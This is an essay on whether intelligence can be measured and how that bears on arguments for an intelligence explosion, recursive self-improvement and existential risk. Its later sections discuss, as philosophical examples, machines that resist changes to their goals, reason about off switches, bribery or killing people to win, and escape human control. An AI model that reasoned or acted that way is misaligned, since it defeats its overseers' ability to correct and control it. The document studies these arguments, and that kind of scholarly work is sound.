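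Kelly is right that if intelligence has many dimensions, many minds can't be ranked against each other, but a machine that outperformed us on every dimension would still be smarter. He argues that no single machine will do this, because engineers can't optimise everything at once. That is a reasonable expectation for machines with similar resources. A machine with far more memory and computing power than its rival may not have to sacrifice any ability, and GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities.

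Kelly also denies that any dimension of intelligence is infinite, and asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at the limit. His own examples are evidence that we are not at the limit of memory or arithmetic, if squirrels remember more hiding places than people can and calculators do arithmetic better. His question is still a good one for dimensions on which people outdo every animal and machine, perhaps including understanding one another.

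Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential growth in intelligence. Kurzweil replied that AI rises by levels, each of which requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Kelly concludes that the effort is growing exponentially while the results improve slowly, one level at a time. But nobody has said how much intelligence a level contains, so steady progress through the levels could mean slow or fast growth in intelligence.

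Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superintelligence, accept much of the criticism. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's website, they agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that more hardware may not always make an AI smarter, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. They answer that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between people and chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

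The comparison with chimpanzees is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence makes sense only if intelligence is a single number. People have outcompeted chimpanzees without anyone measuring either species on a common scale. The comparison shows that such a gap is possible, but not that there is as much room above us as there is between us and chimpanzees. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that brains have limitations that machines lack.

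### What would explode

Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from two events that people often call by the same name. One is a speed explosion, in which computing power increases rapidly. The other is an intelligence singularity, in which intelligence would become infinite in finite time.

Running faster does not always make an agent more intelligent. If an agent and its surroundings both run twice as fast, the agent behaves exactly as before. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions. That improvement may have a limit, because the agent still has the same information to work with.

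Hutter imagines a society of simulated people on computers that keep getting faster. If their whole world accelerates with them, the only change they notice is that events outside seem to slow down. People outside see the simulation accelerate until they can no longer follow it, and eventually it may look like random noise. He concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without either group observing it.

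Hutter also shows that a change of scale can easily create a singularity. Suppose chess programs improve steadily, so that at time *t* the best one has intelligence *I* = *t*, where perfect play is 1. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the same programs score 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and reach infinity at time 1. He prefers the original scale, on which the last thousandth is only a small improvement. But he adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which survives, as a split second decides a race. So even a correct measure of machine intelligence might be a poor guide to how much that intelligence matters.

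### Why the limit need not be near us

Physics limits how far intelligence can increase. *From AGI to ASI* lists several physical limits, including the speed of light, a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and a maximum amount of information in a finite region with finite energy. The last of these means that such a region can hold only finitely many different machines, so one of them must be at least as intelligent as any other. Expanding into space would raise the limit, but slowly. The paper also lists limits that no amount of hardware removes, such as problems that no program can solve and events that nobody can measure precisely enough to predict. It warns that we cannot tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

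The brain computes far less than known physical limits allow for the power it uses. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Hutter cites estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetical operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the limit would allow several hundred times as many operations for the same power, and a one-gigawatt data centre draws fifty million times as much power as a brain. These figures for computation would show that intelligence has as much room to grow only if more computation always brought more intelligence.

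There are other reasons to doubt that people are near the top. The birth canal limits how large a human brain can be at birth, and brains lack the fast signals and easy copying that Gubrud expected to put machines ahead. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. Hutter knows of no good argument that people are close to the top even among possible biological minds. He doubts that we are nearly optimal at achieving our goals, but he can't rule it out, because behaviour that seemed irrational has often turned out to be sensible once someone identified the right goal.

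Machine intelligence might also stop increasing well before it reaches the limits set by physics. Ord mentions that silicon chips, neural networks and training data could each reach its limits first. Kelly points out that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out one such practical ceiling. In its model, machines can do a share *α* of research tasks, and people have to do the rest. With unlimited computing power, research capacity rises only to

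*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *L* is the amount of human labour and *σ*, which is less than 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If *σ* is 0.5 and machines can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is 100 times what the people could achieve alone. At 99 per cent it is 10,000 times. The ceiling exists only as long as some tasks still need people, and it can be very high even then.

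## Whether the intelligence explosion argument needs a fixed quantity

Machines will reach whatever levels of intelligence are possible above ours only if each generation can build a more intelligent one. Premise 3 of the argument for unlimited intelligence is that they can, because greater intelligence brings greater ability to build intelligent machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defends this idea first with a measure of intelligence and then without one.

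### The argument with a measure

The first version has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". He counts as defeaters only things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as wars, shortages and a decision not to try. This condition doesn't make the argument trivially true, because the argument would still fail if machines lacked the ability.

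He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he expects people to create AI by a method they can improve, such as a learning algorithm. Brain simulation isn't such a method, because making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

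For the third, he imagines a series of machines, each of which designs the next. The first is more intelligent than its designer by some amount, *δ*, and he argues that every later machine will exceed its own designer by at least *δ*. His argument rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. The thesis is false if returns diminish. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the second is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, and the gains keep halving. The machines will then keep improving but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designer.

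Chalmers admits that the argument depends on the scale. If it works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. Here are four machines, each built by the one before, on three scales that rank them in the same order:

| Machine | Score *s* | log₂ *s* | *s*/(1 + *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
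| Third | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

If intelligence is measured by score, each machine builds one twice as intelligent as itself, so the proportionality thesis is true. It's false on the logarithmic scale, because the second machine is twice as intelligent as the first (2 against 1), but the machine it builds is only one and a half times as intelligent as the one the first built (3 against 2).

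The scale also affects what counts as superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligent machine must be as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. If the mouse scores 2 and the person scores 16, the machine has to score 30. On the logarithmic scale the mouse is at 1 and the person is at 4, so the machine has to reach 7, which corresponds to an original score of 128. A machine with an original score of 64 is superintelligent on the original scale but not on the logarithmic one. On the last scale no machine could qualify, because it would need more than 1.

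Chalmers responds by considering only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. We intuitively rank people above mice, but intuition gives us little basis for deciding whether the gap is 14 points or three doublings.

### The argument without one

Chalmers offers his second version to people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that anyone can compare it between people and machines. It uses two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more *G*. *H* is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. If people can build a machine with more *G* than they have, and enough extra *G* always brings more *H*, both will explode unless something prevents it. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning.

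In the proof, *G*(*x*) is the amount of *G* that a system *x* has, and *G*′(*x*) is the most *G* in any system that *x* can create. Self-amplification requires two things. We must be able to create a system with more *G* than we have, and whenever one system in the series has *k* times as much *G* as another, it must also have at least *k* times as much *G*′. Suppose people can build a machine with 1.1 times their own *G*. That machine has at least 1.1 times their *G*′, so it can build one with 1.1 times *its* own *G*, and so on. After *n* generations, *G* is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, which is more than 100 times after 49 generations. *H* does not have to grow in proportion to *G*, but for every level of *H*, some level of *G* must guarantee it.

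The argument doesn't specify what *G* is, which capacities *H* stands for, or how much *G* it takes to get them. It can still be valid, because it covers any *G* that meets certain conditions, so it is unfair to object to its logic on the grounds that it replaces one undefined quantity with another. But its validity is no evidence that anything meets those conditions.

The condition on *G* is also too easy to meet. Any endless series of machines, each able to build a better one, meets it if we number the machines 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on and use those numbers as their *G*. Every machine then builds one with twice its own *G*, even if the improvements shrink towards nothing. The machines whose gains halve each time never become more than 21 per cent more intelligent than their original designer, yet their *G* doubles at every step. The link to *H* fails in that case, because no machine in the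 series is twice as intelligent as the designer, however high its *G*.

So the argument needs a stated level of *H*, such as the ability to do all AI research without people, and a reason to think that machines will reach it. It doesn't need a unit of intelligence, because a ranking is enough to tell whether a machine has built a better one and whether it has reached the stated level. It also doesn't need *G* to amplify itself forever or in every kind of machine. Chalmers points out that enough generations of one kind would suffice. But a defender has to name *G* and *H* and give evidence about them.

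Chalmers accepts that whether *G* correlates with *H* is a substantive question. Programming ability might explode without bringing any ability to solve scientific or social problems, and he finds an explosion in happiness less plausible than one in science. He adds that *G* only has to correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have *H*, so an unhappy designer might still build happy machines.

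### The replies of 2012

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) responds to 26 commentaries on his paper. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answers that every step in his series is at least *δ* by definition, so the steps can't shrink towards zero. This is correct but leaves open whether machines can keep taking steps of that size. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on people. Chalmers replies that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion by that measure would matter. This reply works because it is about *H*.

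Chalmers thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it. He repeats a parody from a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. Suppose we trained a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect that. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains limit what any teaching can achieve. A defender of the original argument can answer that AI designers can change the machine's "brain", while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have. That is a reason to expect returns to diminish later in AI than in teaching, though it doesn't show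 that they stay proportionate.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on the thesis. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. It would be far beyond us even if it were no cleverer than the physicists who built the bomb. This comparison doesn't require a scale of intelligence either, because it uses the time taken to reach a known result.

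### Turing and the average person

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines the thesis that the commentators had neglected. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines might match humans in it, but he attacks the assumption about growth.

Chalmers had supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He said that a relatively small difference in their design abilities led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns will hold up through a long series of self-improving machines.

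Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and the ability to design. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. Chalmers could avoid this problem by talking only about design ability, but then Turing's computers would need some design ability, and it isn't obvious that they had any. Thorstad also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. To call that difference small and the difference between a computer and nothing of importance large, Chalmers would have to measure both in the same unit, and no known unit applies to all four.

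These objections weaken the example more than they weaken the argument from *G*. Thorstad accepts that Chalmers can do without the word "intelligence", but then the evidence has to be about whatever replaces it. Language models now do part of the work of building language models, which is evidence of that kind.

Thorstad's own evidence for diminishing returns mostly uses quantities with clear units. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty US-approved drugs, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent vastly more on research. He argues that ideas get harder to find because of the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face the same difficulty. This is a serious reason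 to expect diminishing returns, though adding researchers fast enough can outweigh them, as it did for chips.

### A unit for Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence with a simple equation, which Thorstad reproduces:

rate of intelligence change = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If optimisation power is high while recalcitrance stays low, an intelligence explosion follows.

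A unit of intelligence is therefore part of the definition of recalcitrance, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose that each step between the four machines above took 10 researcher-years. This is the recalcitrance on each scale, in researcher-years per unit:

| Step | Score *s* | log₂ *s* | *s*/(1 + *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second machine | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Second to third | 2.5 | 10 | 113 |
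| Third to fourth | 1.25 | 10 | 191 |

Recalcitrance falls on the first scale, stays the same on the second and rises on the third, although the machines are identical and each step takes the same 10 researcher-years of work on all three. A forecaster who says recalcitrance is falling has to say on which scale, and why that scale matters.

The equation makes sense for things that have a unit. The Decoder describes METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over the contest, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent speed-up, a figure that METR calls very uncertain. If this is roughly right, the equation gives a usable forecast of training time, though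 not of intelligence. A team that puts in 160 hours a week should then make training about 10 per cent faster each week until the easier ideas run out.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) tries to define self-improvement by work instead of an intelligence score. A system makes a positive "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next comparable improvement, or achieves a bigger one with the same resources. This is clear enough for training speed, since one 1 per cent speed-up is comparable with another. It's less clear when the first improvement is that a model invents fewer facts and the next is that its successor proves harder theorems. Deciding whether those improvements are comparable amounts to choosing a scale.

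### Thirty-three million times, or twenty-five doublings

Thorstad asks for a clearer notion of intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, he says, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He expects many readers to find this implausible, and asks anyone who believes it to explain what kind of intelligence has grown so much and why the ability to design machines should grow in proportion to it.

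The same increase is about 25 doublings. If we measured intelligence by the logarithm of the number of transistors, it would have risen from about 11.8 to 36.7, so computers would be only three times as intelligent as in 1972. Neither number helps us predict what the computers of 2022 could do.

Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, citing research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The result for games depends on the scale used, since a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in playing strength. Thorstad can fairly reply that anyone who prefers to measure strength must explain why strength, rather than rating, should determine the ability to build better machines.

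Measurements of language models raise the same problem. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150.0 | 24.2 points higher |
| METR's time horizon, 50% success | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | About 61 times as long |

The index values come from Epoch AI's 2026 table of models, and the time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If GPT-5's figure fell by the full 20 per cent and GPT-4's stayed the same, the increase would still be about 49-fold.

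Two models are too few to show the shape of a curve, but Ho and colleagues found that their capability index rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the time horizon. Ord describes the recent growth in time horizons as exponential or perhaps faster. When a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the same few years of progress can correctly be described as steady when measured by the index and explosive when measured by the time horizon.

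Even on the index, how much better GPT-5 is depends on the benchmark. Under the index's formula, a gain of 24.2 points multiplies a model's odds of success by about 7 on WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and by about 160 on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

### Timing an explosion

Some facts are the same on every scale. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 on both measures and came out 29 months later. Timing the gaps between milestones is one way to describe how fast AI is improving without choosing a unit of intelligence.

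But timing alone doesn't show acceleration. If the second milestone comes two years after the first, and the third only one year after the second, progress may have sped up, or the third milestone may have been easier to reach. A better method is to compare how long two routes take to pass the *same* milestones. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of a paper of 28 September 2026, does this by defining an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. The unit is a year of progress at the ordinary pace, so the definition doesn't require measuring how much intelligence a year adds. In a similar example from Ord, people alone would reach capability *A*(*t*) at time *t*, and AI assistance changes this to *A*(10*t*). Each year then brings a decade's worth of progress, whatever scale *A* is on.

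The method is hard to apply once machines have sped up research, because nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without them. And if people alone would never have reached some milestone, there is no ordinary date to compare with.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of take-off based on world output, which doesn't require measuring intelligence. Take-off is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output has a zero and a unit, and doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year. Adjusting output for prices becomes difficult when machines make some services almost free, but statisticians already have methods for that.

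The economy may react late, though. Suppose a company automates its research and makes five years of progress in six months, while world output grows by 4 per cent. This is an intelligence explosion by GovAI's definition, but it isn't yet a fast take-off by Christiano's, and might never lead to one. A slow take-off in his sense isn't necessarily safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano, who has long expected AI to take off relatively gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This is consistent with his view of take-off, which is about growth rather than control.

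Other definitions are based on the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses the point at which systems can fully build their own successors. Reaching that point is an event, so defining it requires no scale, but it doesn't guarantee that the successors will be better. One can also measure the share of the research that machines do. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. A percentage like this depends on a task distribution, since a quarter of the tasks may take much more or much less than a quarter of the hours.

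| Definition | What it looks at | What somebody has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human level to superintelligence | Both levels |
| Christiano | Whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | How to adjust output for prices |
| GovAI | Years of ordinary progress made in months | The ordinary pace |
| Anthropic | Whether AI can build its successors unaided | What counts as help from people |

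### Efficiency and the length of a generation

Economists and philosophers published several models of an intelligence explosion in 2026, and they don't all track the same thing. Ord starts from an equation that many of them share,

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ,

where *A* is some measure of capability. If *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially, and if *r* is greater than 1, it reaches infinity at a definite date. But *r* depends on the scale. If *A* grows exponentially, log *A* grows at a constant rate, so *r* is 1 for the first measure and 0 for the second.

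Tom Davidson and colleagues avoid the problem, as Ord explains, by letting *A* stand for computational efficiency. They assume machines that already do research as well as people. The size of the AI workforce is then *C* × *A*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, twice as many machine researchers can work on the same chips. This gives *A* a ratio scale for a physical reason, much as Thomson's ideal engine did for temperature. With *C* fixed, the model gives

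*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Here *λ* measures how much extra researchers speed up progress when some of them duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With that *λ*, growth is faster than exponential if *β* is 0.3 and slower than exponential if *β* is 0.7.

Ord points out that this is really an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, because the machines become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, since machines could also work on making their successors cleverer. But unlimited efficiency wouldn't necessarily make them better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and machines may stop improving at work that is harder to grade.

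Ord adds an analysis of generation time, the time each system takes to produce its successor. He proves that capability becomes infinite within a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the machine researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every generation takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and even enormous improvements in each can't make capability infinite.

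Generation times are in months, so they don't depend on how anyone measures intelligence. The condition on improvements depends on it only a little, because if *A* grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Thorstad reports a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. On a logarithmic scale, that is one doubling, then about ten, then infinitely many, still at 18 months. The choice between *A* and log *A* affects whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity. If intelligence is measured by a success rate, however, it can't grow without limit, because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

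Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. He thinks it plausible that progress will accelerate from exponential growth at human speed to much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and eventually level off. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

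He also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from a short run of data. A well-defined unit doesn't remove this difficulty. World population is a very clearly defined quantity, yet a famous 1960 model, which Thorstad cites, projected that its accelerating growth would reach infinity by 2026.

### Researchers, elasticities and the missing link

The paper of 28 September measures an explosion by calendar time and explains it by the number of researchers. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, according to GovAI, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. According to the paper, limited hardware, tasks that resist automation, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote the paper, as did senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in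 a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

A million copies of one system may not be "equivalent" to a million different people, because the copies may all have the same blind spots and so achieve less. The paper recommends that companies report how much of their research is automated, how they divide their research spending, how they use AI in high-stakes decisions and how fast they are progressing. Of these, only the speed of progress requires a measure of capability.

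Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concentrate on the strength of the feedback, which they measure with elasticities. If 10 per cent more capability makes research 8 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.8. Acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. In the simplest kind of loop, elasticities of 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.72, so a 10 per cent gain in capability leads to a further gain of 7.2 per cent, then one of 5.2 per cent, and so on towards zero. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

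Some choices of scale don't matter when we multiply elasticities. If we replace a quantity in the middle of the loop with its square, the elasticity leading into it doubles and the one leading out of it halves, so the product is unchanged. But the scale we choose for capability itself still affects whether its growth looks exponential or linear.

A note for METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for research that needs no people at all. Its question is instead whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that it isn't yet, though it appears to be getting stronger. The least certain part,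 according to the note, is how much an increase in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. This is the link from *G* to *G*′ in Chalmers's argument, and nobody has measured it well.

The paper also allows that the link from *G* to *H* may fail. It distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities because AI systems might get better at optimising the benchmarks of AI research without getting better at other economically valuable work. Each generation could then be better than the last at training small models quickly but no better at running a hospital.

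## Whether arguments for catastrophic risk change the meaning of "intelligence" midway

Even if machines keep building more capable machines, catastrophe follows only if people lose control of them and the machines' aims conflict with ours. Some philosophers think the usual argument for catastrophic risk uses "intelligence" in one sense when it deals with control and in another when it deals with aims.

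Changing the meaning of a word partway through an argument is called equivocation. Here is an everyday example:

- Drivers can reverse a forty-tonne lorry into a loading bay.
- Most people can become drivers within a few months.
- So most people can learn to reverse a forty-tonne lorry within a few months.

The first line is true of lorry drivers, and the second is true of people who take an ordinary driving test. The conclusion might still be true, but this argument gives no reason to believe it. Driving a lorry includes most of what car drivers do, but that doesn't fix the argument, because people may learn the easy part of a skill quickly and the rest slowly.

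### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find this mistake in the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

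The orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), treats intelligence and final goals as independent, like axes at right angles on a graph. Final goals are those an agent pursues for their own sake. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

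Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at arranging his life to satisfy it.

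Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for this kind of intelligence, which they call instrumental. But they think the singularity claim is about general intelligence, because Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming people in virtually all domains of interest. People can reflect on their goals as well as pursue them, and sometimes abandon a goal as pointless or wrong. If each premise is true only in its own sense of "intelligence", no conclusion follows from combining them. Müller and Cannon add that this problem remains even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because the thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part.

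They then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. They see no reason why a superintelligence would keep counting sand if both premises are about general intelligence, since a person brought up to count sand could come to see it as a waste of time.

If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, it's unclear why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go better than people do but threatens nobody, because it considers only moves on the board. A more dangerous successor would have to work out that it can't win while switched off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon think the ability to consider things beyond the board is part of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can realise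 that killing everyone would improve its chances at Go could not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

They conclude that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, though they acknowledge that they may have missed one. They don't conclude that AI is safe, because instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

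### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can. He leaves open how often it would, and asks whether reflection would change its goals.

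Suppose a machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and considers switching to preserving ecosystems. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Häggström allows for special cases. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal, and offer 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first machine would then agree, because changing its goal would result in more paperclips.

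This is a good argument about a machine with one fixed final goal, but it assumes that machines can have such goals. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that any machine that did so had never really had paperclips as its final goal, which he concedes is somewhat circular. He also suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want. A trained machine might be confused in the same way.

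Häggström also argues that a superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing everyone is wrong, but would not necessarily agree that it is, because intelligence includes rejecting false claims. If "wrong" just means "bad for winning at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is wrong is false when the killing makes no difference to the number of wins.

His argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that knew them would act on them. He is sceptical that all three of these contested philosophical claims are true but doesn't rule it out. Even if they were, we might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

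So Häggström thinks the possibility of moral truth lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if there is a 20 per cent chance that all three claims are true, and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if they aren't, the overall risk is at least 8 per cent. The calculation shows how doubt about the three claims affects an estimate of the risk, but the 10 per cent figure needs separate support.

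### Can one meaning serve both premises?

When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers online, one reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI say only that a superintelligence *could* escape control. Müller and Cannon had meant that it definitely would, but agreed that the argument might not require this. Other readers said that an agent can consider a moral claim without being moved by it. Müller replied that, on his and Cannon's interpretation, the orthogonality thesis rules out even considering such claims. Bostrom's thesis doesn't rule this out, since he explicitly allows for moral beliefs that motivate an agent, as long as some other desire can be strong enough to override them.

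Both premises do seem plausible if "intelligence" means skill at predicting and planning across a very wide range of real situations, including those that involve people. A machine with enough of this skill would understand off switches, bribes and what people believe about ethics. It need not care about ethics, just as a scholar can explain a religion's dietary laws better than most believers without following them.

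Müller and Cannon could object that nobody fully understands a moral reason without being moved by it, so a machine without moral motives wouldn't be superintelligent. This would save their point about the word, but the danger would remain, because a machine that lacked only the moral motive could still plan better than we can, whatever we called it. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, and that some of them are physically possible. In the LessWrong version, *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, he says that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be better terms.

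The repaired argument shows only that a superintelligence could have a harmful goal and that people could lose control of it. The likelihood of either depends partly on how reflection affects a machine's goals, so Müller and Cannon's objection still matters. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, says that reflection might leave nearly any goal in place, lead every machine to the same goal, or lead to one of several. In the last case, designers would have to start a machine with a goal close enough to a good one.

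### Three notions in one book

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer using the name Fods12, finds three notions of intelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks people do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at means and ends. (David Thorstad's charge against Chalmers is a separate one, about intelligence and the ability to design.) Fods12 judges how plausible four of Bostrom's predictions are on each notion:

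| Prediction | Human range of tasks | Single quantity | Means and ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast take-off | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the "superpowers" | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

The superpowers are six abilities that Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. No column makes all four predictions likely, and Fods12 considers this fatal to the argument. The entries are Fods12's judgements, which Fods12 admits are vague and subjective.

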